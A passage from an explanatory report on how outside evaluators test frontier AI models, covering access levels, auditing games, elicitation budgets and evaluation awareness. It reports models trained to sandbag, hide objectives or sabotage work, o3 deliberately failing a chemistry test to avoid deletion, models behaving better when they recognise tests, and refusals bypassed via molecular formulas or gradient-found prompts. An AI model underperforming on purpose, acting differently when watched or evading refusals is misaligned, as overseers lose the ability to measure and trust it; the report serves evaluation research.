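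Automation can also make a short window more productive by searching for problems that nobody specified in advance. Anthropic had twenty AI agents investigate Opus 4.6 at once, collected their findings, and asked a model to suggest twenty new directions for the next group. It repeated this about fifty times, for a total of roughly a thousand investigations. The agents found, for instance, that the model reliably refused plain requests to synthesize controlled substances but occasionally complied when the same requests used molecular formulas. An outside team could do something similar if the developer allowed it enough requests.

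But this approach requires trust in the AI doing the work. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing that same model and to analyze the results. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation. It also warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

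Some work is hard to speed up. To learn whether a model helps people plan dangerous biology, researchers may need to recruit participants and compare how well they do with and without it. More computing power won't make the participants work faster. Apollo Research points out that other risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of the model. An evaluator can't learn that by testing the model.

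### Would more time help?

The case for longer testing windows rests mostly on reasoning about the work involved. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra weeks make hidden abilities easier to find because evaluators can build custom tests and repeat them. They don't measure this effect, and their discussion of time frames cites no experiment that does. A direct test would give similar teams the same model for one, two and four weeks, then compare what they found. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether the fourth week typically reveals a serious danger or only makes estimates more precise. The closest available evidence comes from individual steps in an evaluation, such as METR's removal of seven faulty tasks, which raised its estimate by 28%.

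Longer windows also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must supervise the testers for longer and may have to delay a release. If the developer keeps the release date and starts the test earlier, the evaluator gets an earlier version of the model, which may differ from the one the public receives. GovAI suggests that a larger team could avoid some of these problems by investigating several areas at once. That would speed up reading transcripts more than work that has to happen in sequence, such as designing an experiment, seeing it fail and designing a better one.

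GovAI also discusses letting the length of a test depend on what evaluators find, and describes one review that was planned for two days but took six. A flexible deadline would suit a case like Apollo's, where the first results raised a question that the original tests could not answer. But it makes planning harder for both sides, and the developer would still decide whether to grant the extra days.

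Even several months may not be enough if access is too narrow. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed their four-month pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against their users.

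## What does testing through an API miss?

Most outside evaluators reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns the model's outputs. With this black-box access, an evaluator can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because a harmful ability may appear only with prompts that nobody tried. In experiments on models trained to hide something, researchers have compared prompting with the search methods that deeper access allows. Those methods sometimes revealed what prompting had missed, but several tools for looking inside a model did worse than good prompting.

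### The argument against black-box audits

The claim that API testing is not enough comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which is a survey of existing techniques, not an experiment. Its argument starts from the fact that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe (a token is a word or word fragment). Testers therefore have to guess which prompts matter, and they miss failures that only other prompts would trigger.

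An API also hides which part of a system produced a response. If a request fails, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve these problems, because the explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

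Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can compare the answers it gives to self-described conservatives and liberals, but matching answers show only that no difference appeared in those conversations. A white-box tester can check whether the model's internal state records the user's politics at all. If no classifier can recover that information, the model has nothing on which to base the flattery. (This is still not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.)

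*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box testing, which works on any kind of model, avoids some risks of deeper access, and measures how the system behaves in practice. The main disagreement is about this last advantage. An evaluator with white-box access can produce failures that no ordinary user could cause, and it is not obvious that these should count against a model that the public will only reach through an API. Casper and colleagues think white-box audits find more problems even in such a model.

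### What each kind of access adds

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one. A basic API returns only the picked tokens.

Token probabilities reveal responses that a model rarely gives. If a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in a thousand tries, a tester who sees only the outputs needs about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of catching this, but one who sees the probabilities may find it in a single query. Probabilities also help testers improve a prompt. If a new wording raises the chance of compliance from 0.1% to 0.4%, the tester knows to keep it, even though the model still refuses nearly every time. Probabilities are less useful for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens in a row.

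Researchers can read some of the information a model is using from its activations. The simplest tool for this is a probe. To detect lying, for example, researchers record activations while the model follows instructions to be honest and then to lie, fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets, and apply it to new conversations. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which people can label with a concept. Researchers can also steer the model by changing its activations as it runs, weakening or strengthening a concept to see how its behavior changes.

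Gradients measure how much an output would change if each input or internal number changed slightly. A tester can use them to calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to produce a harmful answer, instead of trying changes blindly. The method is harder to apply to text than to images, since a word can't change by a tiny amount, but approximations work. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Black-box testers can get some of this benefit by running a gradient search on an open model and reusing the resulting prompts on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

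Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine all its calculations. It can bring back abilities that earlier training suppressed without removing.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The researchers invented 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such error was overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake documents describing the errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

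Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

| Team | What the team could use | Person-hours until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Not found after more than 70 |

Team 3 had the weights but in practice only prompted the model. It used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team started answers with what looked like private notes, which got the model to mention reward models and a fictional Oxford study about them. The team then found the fake documents by searching the training data. Access to the data therefore seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search by meaning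 could have replaced the sparse autoencoder that made Team 1 so fast.

Team 4 could have succeeded in principle, because the model would describe all the errors when asked about the Oxford study by name. But without the data, the team had too many explanations to consider and could not rule out, for instance, that the developer had trained each odd habit directly.

The game can't show how much each kind of access helps, because the teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic. The fake documents also stated the secret outright, although they made up only one in 10,000 of the documents in the main training collection. With a real flaw, there might be no training document that describes it.

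### Models that hide their ability

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, proved harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which scored well on certain tests only if the prompt contained a hidden password. The other team had to identify those two. It had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also fine-tune the models.

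| Model | What it was | Team's stated chance of sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on a hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with a habit of switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless weak model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

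For a classification to count as correct, the team's confidence that a model was sandbagging had to be at least 90% for a sandbagger and no more than 50% for a harmless model. By this standard, the team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence to meet these thresholds. Even so, the team wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

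Cedar's wrong answers looked natural because it had learned to copy the outputs of a real, weaker model. Prompting also misled the team, because some harmless models improved more with a new prompt than Cedar did, and even unrelated prompts such as Bible verses could raise scores.

The probes' deception scores were clearly higher for Cedar across many tests, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. It had some reason for caution, since the same kind of probe gave high scores to Baobab's double negatives, a habit the opposing team had added expecting it to cause false alarms. The evaluators could see that the double negatives were responsible for the high scores but had no clean way to correct for them.

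Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct answer to a test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test, where it would have exposed Oak. Fine-tuning also raised harmless Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, which kept the team suspicious. An evaluator accusing a model of sandbagging can't accept that kind of error, but one who only wants to measure a model's capability can, since the higher score is still a real result.

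### Tampering as a test

Engineers often test a structure under more stress than they expect it to bear. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to models that were supposed to have forgotten dangerous biology knowledge. They produced 64 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using eight "unlearning" methods, and added one version from earlier work. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered activations or weights.

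The most successful unlearning method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A black-box tester, limited to prompt attacks, could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, on 60 of them.

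These results partly answer the objection that tampering reveals failures no user could cause. A model's resistance to some kinds of tampering helped predict its resistance to new prompt attacks. Adding tampering improved the predictions modestly, raising the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases from 0.77 to 0.83 when four attacks were used as predictors. Fine-tuning generally overstated what prompts could extract, so it is better suited to making a cautious upper estimate than to forecasting what users will extract. All the unlearned models came from a single small model, and larger ones may respond differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many such attacks into a common toolkit so evaluators can repeat them on other models.

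### Where prompting did better

Black-box methods can succeed when a model does little to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but this was lost when it averaged scores across thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues caution that the saboteurs had no training in concealment and that a model aware of the test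 might have behaved well throughout.

Prompting also did best in a larger comparison that used models trained not to confess. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to identify the behavior using ordinary chat plus one extra tool. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best three tools, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, all used a second model to write many varied prompts. None required access to the model's internals, but they needed an interface that, unlike an ordinary chat product, let the investigator prefill answers, write text without the usual chat format, or have the model write the user's side of a conversation.

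White-box tools helped on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which steered activations toward honesty, worsened results almost everywhere. The models responded by admitting to faults they didn't have, the investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from them.

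Some apparent successes of white-box tools may come from asking the model better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit.

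Prompting is worse at revealing behaviors that appear only in narrow situations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box auditors missed a hidden loyalty unless they knew whose interests the model served. Fine-tuning may help here too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a restricted form can bring out hidden behaviors even when auditors don't know what triggers them, though nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing tools.

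### A mathematical limit

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly a black-box estimate can go wrong when the trigger for bad behavior is rare in tests. Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain a trigger and δ the larger share in real use. Let *L*, between 0 and 1, be the extra harm the model does when it meets a trigger. On all other prompts it behaves exactly like a safe model. After *m* random test prompts, the expected error of any estimate of real-world risk is, in the worst case, at least

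(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The second factor is the chance that no test prompt contained a trigger. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models give identical answers, and the tester can only guess between two levels of risk that differ by δ*L*. The tester is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess misses by at least half the difference, which gives the factor of one quarter.

Suppose *L* is 1 and triggers make up one in 10,000 test prompts and one in ten real ones. The unsafe model then does harm in 10% of real uses. After 1,000 test prompts, there is a 90% chance that no trigger has appeared, and the expected error is at least 2.3 percentage points. After 30,000 prompts, this minimum falls to about 0.1 points.

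The result is much weaker against a tester who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. For that case, Srivastava's bound is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 0.002 percentage points in this example. Srivastava places the triggers at random in the proof, so they are as rare in real use as in tests and do little damage. To get a large gap between tests and real use with such a tester, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic trigger that only someone with a secret key can produce. That assumption fits a deliberately planted backdoor better than a danger that arose by accident.

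Srivastava also shows that a white-box tester with a good probe can estimate the risk to any desired accuracy. But in that proof the white-box tester may also draw on samples from real use, which the black-box tester never sees. Part of the advantage therefore comes from knowing how people will use the model, and a developer could share that information without giving access to the model's internals.

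### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may fit Srivastava's description even if no one planted a trigger. If it behaves badly only when a situation seems real, the signs of real use are the trigger, and they are rare in tests by definition.

Outputs alone can be misleading about how well a model recognizes evaluations. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated 2.3% of the time, down from 11% for its predecessor. But O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that the same testing found Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72%. A tester who relied on the model's remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

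Apollo Research has evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In a joint project with OpenAI, it edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often the model took covert actions. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so the original test had detected covert actions but understated their rate by almost half. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

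Awareness that a model doesn't express is harder to study. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for it in activations, using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes that shares its title with O'Brien's report, gives the results from Anthropic's system card for each turn of the model's test conversations:

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
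|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Unspoken awareness was about six times as common as spoken awareness. Anthropic found signs that the model privately suspected a test in about 29% of conversations. It considered this rate low enough, together with other evidence, to think it understood the model's unusual behavior reasonably well. The white-box method also seems to miss many cases. It clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the 1.1% of turns in which the model openly mentioned a test.

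Such a method is hard to check because there is no independent record of what a model recognized. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model it studied, with a score above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt doesn't prove that the model recognized a particular test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create the missing record. They trained a model to add a special marker to its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers can then compare a probe's output with the marker.

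Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. It wants outside evaluators to be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune the model, test versions with weaker safeguards, and suppress evaluation awareness by steering. When Anthropic did such steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior increased. Apollo argues that if a developer's own staff use a technique like this, outsiders should have it too.

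The case that API testing misses something is strongest for tests of propensity, where a model can behave well when watched. It is weaker as an argument for full white-box access, because the o3 experiment required control over the model's written reasoning but not access to its activations, and a developer could offer that control through an API.

### Do trained models resemble real ones?

Most of these comparisons used models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The researchers could check evaluators' findings against a known problem, which isn't possible with real models. But a problem trained in deliberately may be easier or harder to detect than the same problem arising by accident.

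Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training tends to leave a small, readable trace inside a model, which could make white-box tools look more effective than they are. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may unlock a password-protected ability more easily than one that a model withholds for its own reasons. On the other hand, their opponents trained Cedar specifically to defeat black-box tests, and few models would defeat them so well by accident.

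The training method alone can change the result. Averaged across tools, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned their behavior from written descriptions and were trained less strongly against confessing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from examples and were trained more strongly against confessing. This difference is larger than the gain from any single tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of interpretability tools in such auditing games carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

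The games are therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Cedar shows that a model can hide an ability for a week from a skilled team that cannot fine-tune it, but it does not show how many commercial models do so. The rankings of tools are less reliable, because they depend on how researchers built the models.

O'Brien offers some evidence from a real model. During a chemistry test, o3 came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. Researchers could see this because the model reasoned about it in writing. Cedar had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so the evaluators had no plan to read.

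## Can a small elicitation budget hide a dangerous capability?

Yes, a test can miss an ability that the model isn't hiding if the evaluator allows too few tokens or attempts, or provides the wrong tools. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recent models solved some tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens in a single attempt. But the effect varies a great deal. On a test of medical questions, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual made almost no difference.

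The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what a determined user could get it to do. Several things widen it:

- The model gets too few tokens to finish a task, or too few attempts at it.
- The scaffold doesn't suit the tasks. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own scaffold, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.
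- Refusals and safety filters stay on, so the evaluator sees a refusal where an attacker might find a way around it.
- The evaluator can't fine-tune the model, while some attackers can.

The size of the gap also depends on which user the evaluator has in mind. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. This definition suits a model that people can reach only through an API. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the evaluator should also count capabilities that fine-tuning brings out.

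### One success in many attempts

If a model solves a task in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 87% in a hundred. An evaluator who tries ten times will therefore probably see only failures on a task that an attacker would probably complete within a hundred attempts.

This calculation needs the success rate on a single task, and an average over many tasks can be misleading. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts across 50 tasks. It might have a 2% chance on each task, so a hundred attempts at each would solve about 43 of them. Or it might always solve one task and never the other 49, so further attempts would not solve any more. The evaluator has to repeat individual tasks to find out which is true.

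According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's Cooling Tower test, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have missed the ability 70% of the time, and three attempts 34% of the time.

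Allowing a model repeated attempts is a realistic test only if an attacker could also fail repeatedly without serious consequences. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably alert the defenders.

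The attacker also has to recognize which attempt worked. Someone testing an exploit can run it to find out, but a laboratory protocol may look equally convincing on paper whether or not it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. Even the 9-point gain overstates what someone who can't recognize the correct answer would get, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where someone can check an answer by running code or verifying a proof, and less so for open-ended expert questions.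 Testing with many attempts and feedback could therefore overstate how much a model helps in biology, while testing with a single attempt could understate how much it helps with hacking.

### How scores rise with more tokens

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt. Until late 2025, the cap rarely mattered much, because models tended to lose track of their work or repeat their mistakes long before they reached it. Newer models can test an idea and try something else if it fails. When the record of a model's work becomes too long, the scaffold can replace the older parts with a summary so that the model can continue.

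AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and the security company Irregular raised the token limits on some of their private cyber tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models benefited less from larger budgets.

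A small elicitation budget can lower the estimate of a model's ability enough to change a safety decision. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons for cyber tasks, defined as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model reached 8 hours, it would add them to the most capable models if it tested with the larger budget, but not if it tested with the smaller one.

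A fixed budget affects the hardest tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

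On that simulated network, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt. The oldest and newest models had leveled off, probably because the oldest could do little more and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks outside cybersecurity. They compared scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with scores at much larger ones.

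| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
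| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only twelve problems. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also differed widely between models. Typical budgets on the two software tests are already large, so the small gains there don't mean that tokens are unimportant for programming. AISI says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on these tests by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, leveled off within that test's tiny usual budget, possibly because the answers depend mostly on what the model already knows.

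Evaluators also have to decide how to divide the tokens between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter attempts solved 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for one long attempt with the same total budget. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long attempt. An evaluator who divides the tokens the wrong way can underestimate a model even when the total budget is large.

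### When more tokens add little

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had allowed any model, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. AISI mentions METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own cyber findings apply to all software engineering.

More tokens don't always help with hacking tasks either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that one model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, but that a much larger budget would have improved its success rate only negligibly. The model seemed to be using up tokens without getting closer to a solution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets did help on Cybench, though unevenly, but brought no meaningful improvement on a test in which models investigated attacks as defenders would.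 Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that test and spent less than some of the other models.

Running out of tokens is weak evidence that a budget was too small. A better check is to plot the score against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If it has leveled off, more tokens probably won't help with that scaffold, although a different scaffold might. METR made such a plot for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that a higher budget was unlikely to help.

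The evaluator can make the plot without extra runs by counting each long run it already has as a failure until the point where that run succeeded, but it has to pay for the long runs first. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, and considers it an open question how well this can work.

METR also notes that benchmarks can overstate ability, because AI agents rarely do as well in real situations. It therefore treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in practice. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. AISI similarly warns that its cyber results don't show how models would perform against a company defending its network. Overstatement of this kind could offset some of the ability that a test misses, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to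 cancel out.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss, which would let anyone fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. They imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

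Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

One biology test asked for long answers about creating biological threats. The ordinary model scored zero because it always refused, while a version fine-tuned to remove refusals beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator with only the ordinary model would have learned almost nothing about what it knew. Even after fine-tuning, the model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

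Training on hacking achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise scores by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Without hints, neither version could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

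OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" capability in either area. OpenAI uses that label for abilities that would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The "worst-case" result was still an estimate, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolds and small training sets, and they acknowledged that a better attempt might bring out more capability.

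METR (2025) reviewed the method without running the tests itself. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's tally comes to eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, including training the model on data closer to an important biology test and showing how scores changed with more computation.

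The sixth urgent recommendation was to set out clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had thresholds for biology, but it did not share them. METR could judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, but without the thresholds it could not judge whether the results fell below them.

### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Nobody knows how much of a commercial model's ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by using password-locked models, which, like the sandbagging models in the UK institute's auditing game, did well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

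On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on problems from one subject often improved performance in others. An evaluator might therefore need only a few harmless examples to bring out a more general ability.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When a weaker model wrote the examples, fine-tuning often recovered only part of the hidden ability, no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without supplying examples, but this failed when the locked model almost never got a problem right, because there was little to reward. Fine-tuning may therefore be least reliable for a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of human experts, since no one could write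 good examples.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered hidden abilities by changing models' activations. They revisited *The Elicitation Game*, an earlier benchmark in which fine-tuning had worked but activation steering had failed. The earlier steering method added a fixed amount to the activations, while Le and colleagues set one measure of the activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly. They recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance in eleven password-locked models. The ability returned only when the measure crossed a threshold, which helps explain why adding a fixed amount often failed.

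A different method disables parts of the model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to underperform, then switched off a small, targeted share of their attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. This restored more performance than switching off randomly chosen heads, though the size of the gain varied between models. When the models were instructed to answer honestly, switching off the targeted heads reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

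Both methods require access to the model's internals, and both start by comparing the model when it performs normally with when it underperforms. The researchers could make that comparison because they had the password or had written the instructions. An outside evaluator testing a commercial model might not know when it was underperforming. Fine-tuning requires only good answers to train on, so it is probably more practical for an outsider, provided the developer allows it.

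These methods may work less well on a naturally hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues gave this warning about fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that unlocking small models took two to four times as many examples when the models were trained with a password from the start as when they were locked afterwards.

### Which limits does the developer set?

Some causes of the elicitation gap are the evaluator's responsibility, such as lacking the money for long tests or the staff to build a good scaffold. Other causes are matters of access, because only the developer can remove them.

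| Limit on the test | Who can remove it | What the evaluator can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on requests or tokens per minute | Developer | Run fewer or shorter attempts |
| Refusals and safety filters | Developer | Look for prompts that get around them |
| No fine-tuning | Developer | Practice on open-weight models |
| No view of activations | Developer | Rely on outputs |
| Too little money for tokens | Mostly the evaluator | Raise funds or test fewer tasks |
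| A poor scaffold or too few tasks | Mostly the evaluator | Hire staff and prepare in advance |

Tokens may cost less than expected. AISI's average attempt cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its cyber suite would cost about $3,550. METR could easily afford such a test, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Smaller groups have less money, and tasks that require billions of tokens would cost far more.

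A developer's rate limit can prevent a test that the evaluator could easily pay for. If all 355 of those attempts used their full allowance, they would need 17.75 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of one million tokens per minute, that would take more than twelve days, which is longer than many evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues also warn that rate limits can leave evaluators with too few results to draw statistically significant conclusions.

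Some limits depend on both the developer and the evaluator. METR uses free access from AI companies, so the companies partly determine its token budget. An evaluator's choice of scaffold may also depend on what the developer tells it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

AISI recommends that evaluators publish the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost in their tests, and some already do. They could also report who set each limit, so that readers know whether a low score came from a test the evaluator chose to keep small or one the developer would not let the evaluator extend.

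## Is the tested model the one that gets used?

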